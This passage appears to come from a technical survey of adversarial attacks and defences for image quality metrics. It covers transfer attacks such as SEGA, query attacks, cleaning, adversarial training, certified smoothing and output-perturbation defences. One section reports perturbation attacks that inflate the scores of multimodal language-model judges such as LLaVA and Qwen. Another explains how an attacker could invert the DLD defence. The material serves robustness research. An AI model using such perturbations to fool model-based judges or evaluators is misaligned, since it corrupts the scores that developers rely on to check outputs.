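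In *SEGA*, Liu and colleagues argue that metrics designed for the same task should have similar gradients. Attacks on classifiers often transfer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that, in tests on medical image classifiers, individual attack methods fooled classifiers they had not been prepared on about 81% of the time, and an ensemble attack 92.3% of the time.

### Why transfer often fails for quality metrics

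Shumitskaya and colleagues suggest in *IOI* that transferred attacks fool classifiers more easily than quality metrics because classifiers all rely on the part of the image that contains the object. Two quality metrics can base their scores on different parts of the same image and can have very different designs. For example, HyperIQA uses a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, while TReS uses a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the image directly.

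They tested transfer between three metrics, using one-step attacks meant to raise the score. The table gives the average change as a share of each metric's range.

| Source metric | Attack | PaQ-2-PiQ | HyperIQA | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaQ-2-PiQ | FGSM | +7.4% | −8.8% | −14.9% |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | IOI | +7.3% | −3.6% | −6.3% |
| HyperIQA | FGSM | +0.2% | +1.0% | −19.0% |
| HyperIQA | IOI | +0.3% | +7.9% | −1.7% |
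| HyperIQA | FACPA | −0.3% | +1.5% | +9.5% |
| TReS | FGSM | 0.0% | −0.4% | +4.1% |
| TReS | IOI | +0.4% | +2.3% | +7.4% |

Most of the images did not raise the other metrics' scores, and many lowered them. The main exception is FACPA, which raised TReS scores more than those of HyperIQA, the metric it was trained to fool. But FACPA's images were badly damaged, with an average SSIM of only 0.627 with their originals.

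Visible damage may also explain some of the drops in score. The FGSM images made for HyperIQA had an SSIM of 0.746 and lowered the TReS score by 19%, while the IOI images had an SSIM of 0.952 and lowered it by less than 2%. TReS may have correctly given noisy images lower scores. Alternatively, the gradients of the two metrics may point in partly opposite directions. An attacker could test which explanation is right with one extra query per image, by subtracting the perturbation instead of adding it. This should raise the TReS score if the gradients are opposed, but will lower it if the damage is the cause.

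Ran and colleagues found little transfer between DBCNN, UNIQUE, TReS and LIQE. They took the images from their direct search against each metric and scored them with the other three. The scores moved by 2–11% of the largest possible change, compared with 18–49% when the attack had queried the metric itself. On the LIVE dataset, TReS had an SROCC of 0.97 with the MOS on images made to fool DBCNN, the same as before the attack.

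LIQE was the hardest of the four metrics to attack directly on two of the three datasets, but it was often the most affected by images made to attack the others. On CSIQ, images made for TReS lowered LIQE's SROCC from 0.86 to 0.72. Attacks generally did not transfer between metrics, which Ran and colleagues consider useful because an image that works on only one metric can help researchers study how that metric differs from the others.

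### Korhonen and You's source network

Korhonen and You blamed poor transfer on the different features that each metric learns. They retrained a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, to pick up more general signs of quality, and crafted their attacks on it instead of on an existing metric.

Liu and colleagues describe the improvement in transfer as limited and point out that retraining takes a lot of computation. But in their own tests on the CLIVE photographs, the method moved HyperIQA's scores by an average of 16.5 points out of 100, compared with 12.2 for SEGA, and its images had a much higher SSIM (0.931 compared with 0.862). However, it largely preserved the images' ranking, with an SROCC of 0.858 between the scores before and after the attack.

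### SEGA: averaging over noise and over metrics

SEGA, the "signed ensemble Gaussian attack", tries to bring the source gradient closer to the target's by averaging out whatever is peculiar to one metric or one exact image. It works as follows:

1. Make ten copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation σ = 10/255, separately for each source metric.
2. Compute the source metric's gradient at each copy.
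3. Average the gradients over all copies and all source metrics. With three sources, this takes 30 gradients.
4. Query the target once with the original image, to choose the direction by the midpoint rule.
5. Move each pixel value by ε = 0.03, about 7.7 levels out of 255, in the direction given by the sign of the average gradient.
6. Cancel some of these changes with two masks, described below.

The averaging over noisy copies is the Gaussian smoothing that NES also uses, but here the attacker computes the gradients directly.

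A simple model suggests how much several sources can help. Suppose the gradients of any two metrics, including the target, have a cosine of c. The average of K source gradients of equal length then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

c · √K / √(1 + (K − 1) · c)

If c is 0.1, one source gives a cosine of 0.1 and three give 0.16. NES would need about 7,700 queries to match three sources on a 224 × 224 colour image. But each extra source helps less, and the cosine cannot exceed √c, or 0.32, however many sources are used. The results for PaQ-2-PiQ and TReS also cast doubt on the model's assumption that every pair of metrics is equally similar.

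Tests against DBCNN on CLIVE show a difference between the two kinds of averaging. The SROCC compares scores before and after the attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Source metrics | SROCC without noisy copies | SROCC with noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA only | 0.836 | 0.670 |
| HyperIQA, Linearity and LIQE | 0.786 | 0.571 |

The noisy copies helped more than the extra metrics. Adding MANIQA as a fourth source improved the attack further, as did using 20 noisy copies instead of 10. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of attacks on classifiers, also finds that combining several sources improves transfer.

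The noise level σ also matters, because too little noise leaves the peculiarities of each source metric in place, while too much averages over images that no longer resemble the original. The linear correlation between scores before and after the attack fell from about 0.7 to 0.6 as σ rose from 5/255 to 10/255, then climbed to nearly 0.8 at 25/255. Liu and colleagues used 10/255 in their main experiments. An attacker couldn't tune σ on a hidden target without extra queries, so the result for DBCNN may slightly overstate the attack's success.

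### The error bound

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the averaged gradient ĝ can be from the target's gradient ∇f:

‖ĝ − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ (Lσ + C/σ) · √2 · Γ((d + 1)/2) / Γ(d/2)

Here d is the number of pixel values and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The last part of the formula is the average length of a random noise image, which is close to √d. The bound makes two assumptions:

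- The target's gradient changes smoothly. Between two images a distance r apart, it may change by at most L · r.
- Each source metric's score differs from the target's by at most C, for every image that the noise could produce.

A larger σ increases the first term of the bound, because the noisier copies lie further from the original, but decreases the second, because the added noise averages out disagreements between metrics. The bound is smallest at σ = √(C/L).

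The bound is far too loose to be a useful guarantee, though. Liu and colleagues expect C to be small because the metrics do the same job. Suppose the metrics never differ by more than 5 points out of 100. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the second term alone allows an error of about 49,500 points per unit of pixel change. The earlier estimate of HyperIQA's response to noise implies a gradient with a length of only about 14, so an attacker who guessed that the gradient was zero would have an error of about 14, thousands of times smaller than the bound allows. A more careful proof can replace the factor of √d in the second term with √(2/π), but the term would still allow an error of about 100.

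The bound also doesn't explain why more sources help. C is the largest disagreement between any source and the target, so adding a source can't reduce it. The proof also uses the exact average over all possible noise, while the attack uses ten samples. The experiments are much better evidence for SEGA than the theorem is.

### The two masks

Taking the sign of the gradient changes every pixel value by the full amount. Where the gradient is tiny, this adds visible noise with almost no effect on the score. The first mask therefore cancels the change wherever the average gradient is smaller than a threshold α, which was 0.02 for CLIVE and 0.005 for KonIQ-10k.

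The second mask cancels the change wherever the JND threshold is below ε. A clear sky with a threshold of 2 levels therefore stays unchanged, whereas Yang and colleagues' JND limit would allow changes of up to 2 levels there.

| Masks used against DBCNN | SSIM with original | Average score change | SROCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.749 | 11.2 | 0.522 |
| JND mask only | 0.808 | 12.0 | 0.629 |
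| Gradient mask only | 0.817 | 12.7 | 0.684 |
| Both | 0.857 | 10.5 | 0.562 |

Together, the masks cut the average perturbation size by 42% and weakened the attack only slightly. Oddly, the attack disrupted the order more with both masks than with either one alone. Random variation between runs seems too small to explain this, since the full attack gave similar SROCC values in two tables (0.562 and 0.571).

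### Where SEGA won and lost

Liu and colleagues tested SEGA on four metrics, each time using the other three as sources. The table gives the SROCC between scores before and after the attack, followed by the average score change in points. FGSM and the universal perturbation each used only one source, and the table shows their results with whichever of the three worked best.

| Target and dataset | SEGA | Universal perturbation | FGSM | Korhonen and You |
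|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA, CLIVE | 0.675 (12.2) | 0.733 (16.8) | 0.825 (8.6) | 0.858 (16.5) |
| DBCNN, CLIVE | 0.562 (10.5) | 0.747 (13.3) | 0.866 (8.0) | 0.883 (8.9) |
| Linearity, CLIVE | 0.504 (17.9) | 0.663 (15.8) | 0.709 (12.4) | 0.802 (14.5) |
| LIQE, CLIVE | 0.831 (15.1) | 0.938 (6.4) | 0.909 (11.3) | 0.899 (10.7) |
| HyperIQA, KonIQ-10k | 0.653 (13.3) | 0.626 (8.8) | 0.764 (12.9) | 0.774 (9.2) |
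| DBCNN, KonIQ-10k | 0.584 (14.1) | 0.758 (7.3) | 0.737 (13.2) | 0.869 (5.6) |
| Linearity, KonIQ-10k | 0.800 (5.2) | 0.560 (6.4) | 0.710 (4.8) | 0.704 (5.3) |
| LIQE, KonIQ-10k | 0.809 (22.1) | 0.899 (16.7) | 0.826 (24.9) | 0.932 (7.2) |

SEGA disrupted the ranking of images most in six of the eight cases, but it had the largest average score change in only four. The midpoint rule may explain part of its advantage in SROCC, since it pushes the scores of good and bad images in opposite directions, whereas a universal perturbation typically raises most scores.

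SEGA's clearest loss was against Linearity on KonIQ-10k, where three other attacks disrupted the ranking more. Liu and colleagues attribute the universal perturbation's wins over SEGA to its more noticeable changes. The SSIM values here support this only weakly, because they are close (0.821 for the universal perturbation and 0.840 for SEGA). Liu and colleagues also trained the universal perturbation on the test images, which gave it another advantage.

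LIQE was the only transformer among the four targets, and every source metric used to attack it was a convolutional network. SEGA changed LIQE's scores a lot, but it changed their ranking less than it did for the other targets on both datasets. This is consistent with attacks transferring less well between different architectures.

Liu and colleagues also tested the rival attacks with all three sources by averaging the perturbations computed from each, but this mostly made the attacks weaker. For FGSM, this isn't a fair test of combining sources, because averaging also shrinks the perturbation. Each FGSM perturbation changes every pixel value by +ε or −ε, so if the three sources' signs are unrelated, averaging reduces the mean size of the change to ε/2. SEGA averages the gradients before taking the sign, so it keeps the full step.

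SEGA's images had an average SSIM of 0.857–0.881 on CLIVE and 0.836–0.840 on KonIQ-10k. The averages were lower for FGSM, at 0.733–0.755, and higher for IOI and for Korhonen and You's attack, at 0.883–0.940. Liu and colleagues judge SEGA's images similar in appearance to those of the last two attacks, but they didn't collect viewers' ratings. They also didn't compare SEGA with random noise of the same strength, so some of the fall in good images' scores may be a correct response to visible damage.

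### SEGA compared with query attacks

Against DBCNN on CLIVE, Liu and colleagues compared SEGA with the two query attacks designed for no-reference metrics.

| Attack | Average score change | SROCC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 6.0 | 0.840 | 28.9 s |
| Ran and colleagues | 41.2 | 0.682 | 29.9 s |
| SEGA | 10.5 | 0.562 | 1.3 s |

SEGA was more than 20 times as fast and had the lowest SROCC, but Ran and colleagues' attack changed the scores almost four times as much. An attacker trying to get one photo past a quality threshold would do far better with their method, if the target allows enough queries.

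The figures for both query attacks are puzzling. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, their attack cut DBCNN's SROCC with the MOS on CLIVE from 0.813 to 0.115. If the scores after the attack had an SROCC of 0.840 with the scores before it, their SROCC with the MOS could not have fallen below about 0.36. The attack must therefore have been much weaker in the SEGA comparison, perhaps because of different settings or a differently trained DBCNN. Ran and colleagues' attack changed scores by an average of 41 points under the midpoint rule, which should disrupt their order far more than an SROCC of 0.682 indicates.

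The perturbations weren't matched for visibility either. SEGA's images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.235 from their originals, compared with 0.082 for Yang and colleagues' attack in its own tests on LIVE. Ran and colleagues normally limit changes to 3 levels, less than half of SEGA's limit.

### Multimodal language models as judges

Developers increasingly use multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, to score the output of image generators. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on such judges with 750 images generated by DALL-E 3, each paired with the text it was supposed to match. The scores therefore measure how well an image fits its description at least as much as how good it looks.

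Six judging methods were each run with two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, in versions with about 7 billion parameters. VQAScore uses the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the text. DSG and TIFA split the text into smaller questions and combine the answers. VIEScore, T2I-CompBench++ and a method called Fooling use a rating from the model.

The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Three existing attacks, which try to make a model misread an image as something else, never raised an average score by more than 1.2 points out of 100 and often lowered it. An attack that used the reference text more directly did better, especially on VQAScore. The table compares the best of the nine existing or adapted attacks with Wang and colleagues' own.

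| Judging method | LLaVA, best other attack | LLaVA, new attack | Qwen, best other attack | Qwen, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | +16.8 | +35.6 | +11.3 | +13.6 |
| DSG | +4.6 | +10.7 | +2.0 | +14.3 |
| TIFA | +6.2 | +9.2 | +6.0 | +8.7 |
| VIEScore | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +11.2 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | +1.1 | +4.0 | +6.2 | +11.2 |
| Fooling | +0.9 | +3.5 | +5.2 | +13.0 |

The new attack uses the gradient of an open model to target responses that many judging methods depend on, rather than one method's score. Its design draws on two of these methods, VQAScore and DSG, so the other four are a better test of transfer. On those four, it raised Qwen's scores by 9 to 13 points but LLaVA's by only 1 to 9. LLaVA's VIEScore ratings started at 89.2, so they had little room to rise.

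The attack also transferred to larger models from the same families. Images made using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the 32-billion-parameter version's scores by 4 to 11 points, depending on the judging method. For LLaVA, images made using the 7-billion-parameter model raised the 13-billion-parameter version's scores by 1 to 13 points.

The attack transferred far less well to an unrelated model, OpenAI's GPT-5. Wang and colleagues write that the images deceived GPT-5, but its average scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.70 points across three judging methods. Random noise raised the larger Qwen model's scores by up to 0.78 points, so gains this small are weak evidence that the attack transferred.

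## How each kind of attack fares against defences

Images made to attack one metric often fail against another because the metrics differ. Defences, which are designed to make attacks fail, are of three kinds. Some clean the image before the metric scores it, for example by compressing it or removing noise. Others change the metric's training so that small perturbations move its score less. The third kind, certified defences, score many noisy copies of the image and use the results to prove a limit on how far a small perturbation can move the score.

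### Restoring both the score and the image

A defence for a quality metric has to recover the score the image had before the attack, whereas a defence for a classifier only has to produce the right label. Recovering the score is harder when the original image already had flaws. Suppose a grainy photo scores 45 and an attack raises its score to 70. A denoiser might remove the original grain along with the perturbation, and the cleaned photo might then score 60, which could be fair for the cleaned photo but is too high for the original.

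Gushchin and colleagues describe ideal cleaning as finding the image x″ that minimises

|f(x″) − f(x)| + λ · D(x″, x)

where x is the image before the attack. The first term restores the score and the second restores the image. Without the second term, any picture with the right score would do. Without the first, a picture that looks right could still contain the attack. A real defence has to approximate this goal without seeing x.

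A defence can reduce the change in score that an attack causes and still make the metric worse at ranking images. In the preprint of the benchmark, Gaussian blur reduced the average score change from 60% of the metric's range to 18%, but it also lowered the SROCC with the MOS on attacked images from 0.453 to 0.347. Blur removes differences in sharpness that the metric needs to rank images, and it lowered the SROCC even on unattacked images, from 0.748 to 0.569.

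### Cleaning the image

Of the 30 defences in the 2025 benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues, 17 clean the image, seven use adversarial training and six are certified methods. Its project page also lists four image datasets and a viewer study with more than 60,000 votes. All the benchmark results in this section come from the 2024 preprint, which covers 25 defences, seven metrics and one dataset, so the published results may differ.

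In the table, an "unaware" attack targets the undefended metric, and an "adaptive" attack can also follow the gradient through the defence. Score changes are percentages of the metric's range.

| Defence | SROCC, no attack | Score change, unaware | Score change, adaptive | SROCC, unaware | SROCC, adaptive | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 60% | – | 0.453 | – | 0 ms |
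| Mirroring | 0.768 | 10% | 88% | 0.710 | 0.356 | 0.01 ms |
| Differentiable JPEG | 0.729 | 12% | 32% | 0.703 | 0.651 | 27 ms |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 17% | 56% | 0.693 | 0.567 | 32 ms |
| Cropping | 0.706 | 16% | 22% | 0.575 | 0.441 | 0.3 ms |
| Rotation | 0.667 | 11% | 19% | 0.582 | 0.502 | 5 ms |
| DISCO | 0.688 | 9% | 55% | 0.677 | 0.505 | 72 ms |
| DiffPure | 0.566 | 17% | 28% | 0.549 | 0.466 | 2,627 ms |

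Mirroring works against an unaware attacker because the perturbation no longer lines up with the features it was tuned to affect. An attacker who knows about the mirroring can mirror the photo, attack the mirrored version, and mirror the result back. This is as easy as attacking the undefended metric, so the score change from this adaptive attack should be about 60%. The higher figure of 88% probably reflects differences between the two tests, such as the attacks or settings used, rather than mirroring making the metric weaker.

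DISCO uses a neural network to rebuild the image from local features. It had the smallest score change under unaware attacks but did much worse under adaptive ones. DiffPure adds noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Adaptive attacks weakened it less, raising the score change only from 17% to 28%, but it removes detail that the metric needs. With DiffPure, a metric ranks unattacked images no better than a metric defended by random noise ranks images under adaptive attack (0.566 and 0.567).

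No cleaning method is best on every measure. Under adaptive attacks, rotation had the smallest score change, but differentiable JPEG, a version of JPEG compression that gradients can pass through, preserved the ranking best. SROCC was lower under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones for every cleaning method that Gushchin and colleagues tested with both, although they write that adaptive attacks had a clear advantage in score change but not in SROCC.

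The results may overstate how well the defences work. Gushchin and colleagues chose each method's settings by its SROCC on the attacked images, so the results for unaware attacks show each method at its best. Randomised defences may also be weaker than they look, because an attacker can average the gradient over many random crops or rotations. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, note that such averaging defeated most randomised defences for classifiers soon after those defences were published.

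The results also vary widely between attacks and metrics. In the preprint, the undefended score change is 60.25 ± 56.59%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. The public MSU leaderboard (2024) shows results for cleaning methods only against attacks that are unaware of the defence, so a reader could choose mirroring without realising how easily an attacker can get around it.

### White-box and black-box attacks against cleaning

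The preprint is loosely worded, but it appears to report that complex cleaning methods such as DISCO and DiffPure weaken white-box attacks more than black-box ones. White-box attacks usually have a larger effect to begin with, so the defence has more to remove. The shape of the perturbation may also matter. Gradient attacks often depend on a fine, precise pattern that is easy to disrupt, whereas Square and Patch-RS leave blocks or patches that a denoiser may keep as part of the picture.

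The evidence for this difference is limited, because the black-box tests used only 50 images and included no transfer attacks. The unaware tests also don't show how well cleaning would work against an attacker who queries a defended service. The service's scores already reflect the defence, so a query attack adapts to it automatically. For example, mirroring would offer no protection, because the search would find an image that works when mirrored.

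Slow cleaning makes query-based attacks take longer. At DiffPure's speed in the benchmark, 10,000 queries would take more than seven hours of processing for a single image. But the service's owner would have to pay for that processing, and honest users would also have to wait.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for metric weights that minimise the average over the training images of

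max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(f(x + δ), y)

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation within the limit, found in practice with a short attack. Here y is the MOS, which may be too high for the attacked image. BiRQA addresses this problem with anchored training. Collecting new ratings throughout training would be impractical.

In *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (2024), Chistyakova, Antsiferova and colleagues adjust the quality scores of attacked images during training. In their preprint, Gushchin and colleagues also lower the mean opinion score (MOS), by an amount that depends on SSIM or LPIPS. They tested this on two metrics, Linearity and KonCept, using a two-step attack with a perturbation limit of 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255.

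Combining the SSIM adjustment with the smallest perturbation limit gave the best results. Larger limits generally made the metrics less robust but improved their SROCC on unattacked images, the reverse of the usual trade-off. This may be because stronger perturbations damage the image more, which makes SSIM a poorer guide to how viewers would rate it.

### Penalising large gradients

Liu and colleagues start from the l∞ result behind FGSM, that the largest score change is about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. They make this sum smaller by adding a penalty to the training loss:

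Loss = ordinary loss + λ · [(f(x + h · sign(∇f(x))) − f(x)) / h]²

The expression in brackets estimates the sum from a small step of size h. Penalising the exact sum would require differentiating the gradient, which is too slow for large networks. The image x + h · sign(∇f(x)) is the one FGSM would produce with a limit of h, so the method also trains the metric to respond less to a small FGSM attack.

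The table shows results on the CLIVE photographs with and without the penalty. The RMSE compares scores before and after the attack, on a 100-point scale.

| Metric | SROCC with MOS, no attack | RMSE, FGSM | RMSE, universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 → 0.859 | 19.2 → 7.9 | 10.6 → 8.1 |
| DBCNN | 0.866 → 0.856 | 32.8 → 19.1 | 14.8 → 10.9 |
| Linearity | 0.832 → 0.820 | 48.1 → 37.0 | 20.8 → 19.4 |
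| MANIQA | 0.876 → 0.871 | 15.5 → 6.6 | 5.8 → 5.6 |

Under FGSM, the SROCC between HyperIQA's scores before and after the attack rose from 0.043 to 0.941. Squeezing all the scores into a narrower range could reduce the RMSE, but it can't explain HyperIQA's improvement because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Linearity improved much less, and its SROCC stayed at about −0.43.

The penalty helped more against white-box attacks than against transferred ones, even in proportional terms. On average, it cut the RMSE by 45% for FGSM, 15% for the universal pattern and 19% for Korhonen and You's attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transferred attacks were weaker to begin with and so left less room for improvement, but that may not account for the smaller proportional cuts. The close match between the penalty and FGSM may explain part of the gap.

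Liu and colleagues didn't test query attacks. In the linear model used for NES, the gain from queries is a fixed share of the white-box gain, so a smaller gradient should reduce both by the same proportion. A smaller gradient would also bring the scores of shifted copies closer together, so rounding or noise would hide the differences more easily.

The step size h affects how much accuracy the metric loses. DBCNN's SROCC under FGSM was 0.577 with h = 0.001, 0.200 with h = 0.01 and −0.383 with h = 0.1, probably because a step as large as 0.1 no longer measures the gradient near the image. However, with h = 0.001, its SROCC on unattacked images fell to 0.788.

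### Building robustness into the network

Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, change the network instead of relying on a special training loss. They insert a block with an orthogonal layer H, which preserves the length of any perturbation that passes through it:

‖H(x + δ) − H(x)‖₂ = ‖δ‖₂

Ordinary layers can amplify a perturbation before it reaches the score. Meleshin and colleagues place the block near the end of the network, remove 10% of the weights, and retrain for five epochs. The other layers can still amplify a perturbation, so this design doesn't provide a guarantee like LipSim's.

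The table compares it with the gradient penalty and adversarial training. The PGD column gives the area under the curve of score gain against the perturbation limit, from 2 to 10 levels, so its values can't be compared with those in the last column. In both columns, lower values mean a more robust metric.

| Metric and defence | SROCC, no attack | PGD, eight steps | Universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
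| Linearity, undefended | 0.926 | 1.821 | 0.465 |
| Linearity, gradient penalty | 0.904 | 1.479 | 0.190 |
| Linearity, adversarial training | 0.855 | 1.373 | 0.322 |
| Linearity, new architecture | 0.921 | 1.481 | 0.360 |
| KonCept, undefended | 0.915 | 1.190 | 1.276 |
| KonCept, gradient penalty | 0.794 | 0.250 | 0.419 |
| KonCept, adversarial training | 0.815 | 0.078 | 0.633 |
| KonCept, new architecture | 0.884 | 0.534 | 0.396 |
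| TReS, undefended | 0.918 | 1.086 | 0.472 |
| TReS, gradient penalty | 0.887 | 0.748 | 0.273 |
| TReS, adversarial training | 0.886 | 1.085 | 0.426 |
| TReS, new architecture | 0.919 | 1.084 | 0.503 |

The new architecture preserved accuracy best on all three metrics. On KonCept, adversarial training almost eliminated the gain from PGD but reduced the SROCC by 0.1. The new architecture roughly halved the gain and reduced the SROCC by 0.03. On TReS, the new architecture made almost no difference to PGD and slightly increased the gain from the universal pattern. This contradicts Meleshin and colleagues' statement that their method consistently improves robustness under all the attacks they chose.

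Before weights were removed, the extra block also nearly tripled the time Linearity needed to score the test images. The gradient penalty, by contrast, slows down training but leaves the finished metric almost as fast as before.

### Certified smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight robustness guarantee for classifiers under l2 perturbations. Their method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. A small perturbation changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change a clear majority.

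A quality metric has no majority label, but it can return the median score of the noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has an l2 length of at most ε, the median for the attacked image must lie between two percentiles of the scores for the unattacked image's copies:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When ε equals σ, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If those percentiles are 55 and 62, no perturbation of that length can move the median outside that range. In practice, the defender estimates the percentiles from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

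The median is a better choice than the mean because a few extreme scores hardly affect it. If five copies score 60, 61, 61, 62 and 96, the median is 61 but the mean is 68.

Gushchin and colleagues test both approaches in their preprint. To use the methods that return a majority label, they divide each metric's range into ten classes and add one class at each end for scores outside the range. Some methods remove the noise from each copy before scoring it. The table compares four of the six certified methods.

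| Certified method | Average score change | SROCC under attack | SROCC, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 2.5% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Majority class, multi-step diffusion denoising | 1.0% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Median score | 10.2% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Median score, denoising | 12.6% | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The changes for the majority-class methods are small partly because their output is coarse. Each class covers a tenth of the range, so a score can move some way without changing class. These methods can also return no answer when no class has a clear lead, which happened in about 5–10% of cases.

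The certified tests used only ten images for each attack. With ten images, an SROCC near zero has a standard error of about 0.33. Averaging over attacks and metrics reduces some of the variation, but not the risk that these ten images are atypical. The results are therefore not reliable evidence that one certified method ranks images better than another.

The guarantees cover only tiny perturbations. The majority-class methods had an average certified radius of 0.18–0.20 in l2 length. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.19 spread evenly over a 512 × 384 colour image changes each value by 0.06 levels out of 255. Changing every value by 3 levels gives a perturbation nearly 50 times as long. The median-score methods guaranteed that perturbations within their certified limit would change the score by no more than about 1.3% of the range, but the attacks moved scores by 10–13%,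 so they must have gone well beyond that limit.

Certified smoothing reduced the effect of these larger attacks, but without a guarantee. It is also slow because, for every image, the metric has to score many copies and the defender has to calculate a new bound.

Later work tries to make certification more accurate and practical. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2025) combines median smoothing with a denoiser trained to preserve the ranking of images. It reports the defended metric's robustness together with its loss of accuracy, so a metric that gives every image the same score does not count as a good defence. *FS-IQA* (2025) smooths a network's internal features instead of the image, which avoids degrading the image with noise. But a bound on features protects against pixel changes only if there is also a limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify them.

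In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) use the gradient of the smoothed model to get tighter bounds. They show the improvement on a task with rotated handwritten digits, so it may not carry over to quality metrics.

### Disturbing the scores that queries return

A defence against query attacks can leave the metric unchanged and alter only the scores it returns. The evidence for this approach comes from classifiers.

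Aithal and Li add random noise to a classifier's output probabilities. In their calculations, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly affects accuracy but makes an NES attack on an ImageNet classifier need about ten billion times as many queries. This increase depends on very small differences between the outputs for shifted images, which averaged 0.00000005 in their calculation on a scale from 0 to 1.

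Quality scores probably respond more strongly. For HyperIQA, the earlier estimate was that the scores of the two copies in an NES pair differed by 0.028 points out of 100. An attacker could use larger shifts, or could reduce noise of one point to about the size of that difference by repeating every query about 2,500 times and averaging the results. The owner could prevent such averaging by always giving the same image the same noise, but larger shifts would still help the attacker.

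Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, disturb scores in a more deliberate way. Their defence, DLD, alters the margin by which a classifier's chosen label leads the next one. A search attack tries to reduce this margin. DLD divides the possible margins into bands of width τ. For a true margin u above the bottom b of its band, it returns one of two values:

high value = b + hτ + (1 − h)u

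low value = b + hτ − hu

Narrow alternating strips within the band determine which value the defence uses. On the low branch, a smaller true margin produces a larger reported one. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, if an attacker reduces the true margin from 8.1 to 7.2, the reported margin could rise from 7.17 to 7.44. The search would then reject a change that had helped. Reversing the search doesn't solve the problem, because on the high branch a smaller true margin produces a smaller reported one.

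Fu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with Square, allowing at most 2,500 queries per image. They also tried three modified versions, which sometimes accept worse candidates or reverse the direction of the search. The table gives the accuracy of the classifier WideResNet-50. AAA is an earlier defence that also alters the returned scores.

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary Square | Strongest version tested |
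|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random input noise | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| DLD | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

AAA makes progress look like failure within each band, so an attacker can get around it by reversing the search. DLD held up much better, but it depends on keeping its settings τ and h secret, and the tests did not include an attacker who knows them. In a band that starts at b, all high values lie above b + hτ and all low values below it, so this attacker can tell which formula DLD used and recover the true margin. In the example, the reported margin of 7.17 is 1.17 above the bottom of the band. Because 1.17 is less than hτ = 1.8, this must be a low value, and the true margin is 6 + (1.8 − 1.17)/0.3 = 8.1.

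### Which defences suit users who need exact scores?

DLD can alter a classifier's scores without changing its chosen label, so it doesn't affect users who need only the label. But users of a quality metric need the score itself. With τ = 6, DLD could shift a quality score by up to 6 points and change the order of images within each band. This might be acceptable for a website that shows only broad ratings, but not for an engineer comparing two compression settings that differ by half a point. Random noise and majority classes have the same drawback.

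Capping queries or watching for near-identical images is better for a private service whose users need exact scores, because neither changes the scores. An attacker might get around these controls by using several accounts, and they do nothing against an image prepared using another metric.

Altering outputs or limiting queries doesn't protect a published metric, since anyone can run a private copy. Robust training suits this case best. It gives a precise, repeatable score at close to the usual speed, although it creates a new metric whose scores aren't interchangeable with the old metric's. Median smoothing also returns a numerical score, and its bounds could help check a disputed result. But it is slow, and it must use the same noise each time if users need to reproduce the score exactly.
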